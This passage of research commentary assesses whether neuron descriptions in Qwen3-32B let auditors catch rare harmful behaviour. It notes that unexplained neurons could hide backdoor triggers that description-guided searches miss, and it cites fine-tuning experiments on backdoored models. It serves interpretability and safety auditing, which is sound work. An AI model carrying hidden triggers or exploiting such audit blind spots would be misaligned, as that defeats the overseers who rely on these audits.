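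One concern is that a sample of text can easily miss a rare pattern. A larger corpus helps, but it can't include text that an attacker hasn't written yet. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2% to 4% of poles that researchers don't yet understand amount to roughly 65,000 to 130,000. An auditor has no reason to assume that the neurons behind a rare harmful behaviour are among the well-understood ones.

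Tigges and colleagues had agents write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is a demanding test of whether a description identifies text that activates a neuron. But an agent that starts from a description will mostly write text that fits it, so it is unlikely to find an unrelated trigger. A search that ignores the description and only tries to raise the activation would be a better test for meanings the description misses.

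Shone and Dunlap's fine-tuning experiments partly answer the objection. Because the backdoored models reused their neurons' existing functions, a description based on ordinary text can remain informative when a rare trigger activates the neuron. But this evidence covers only behaviour that developers added by fine-tuning.
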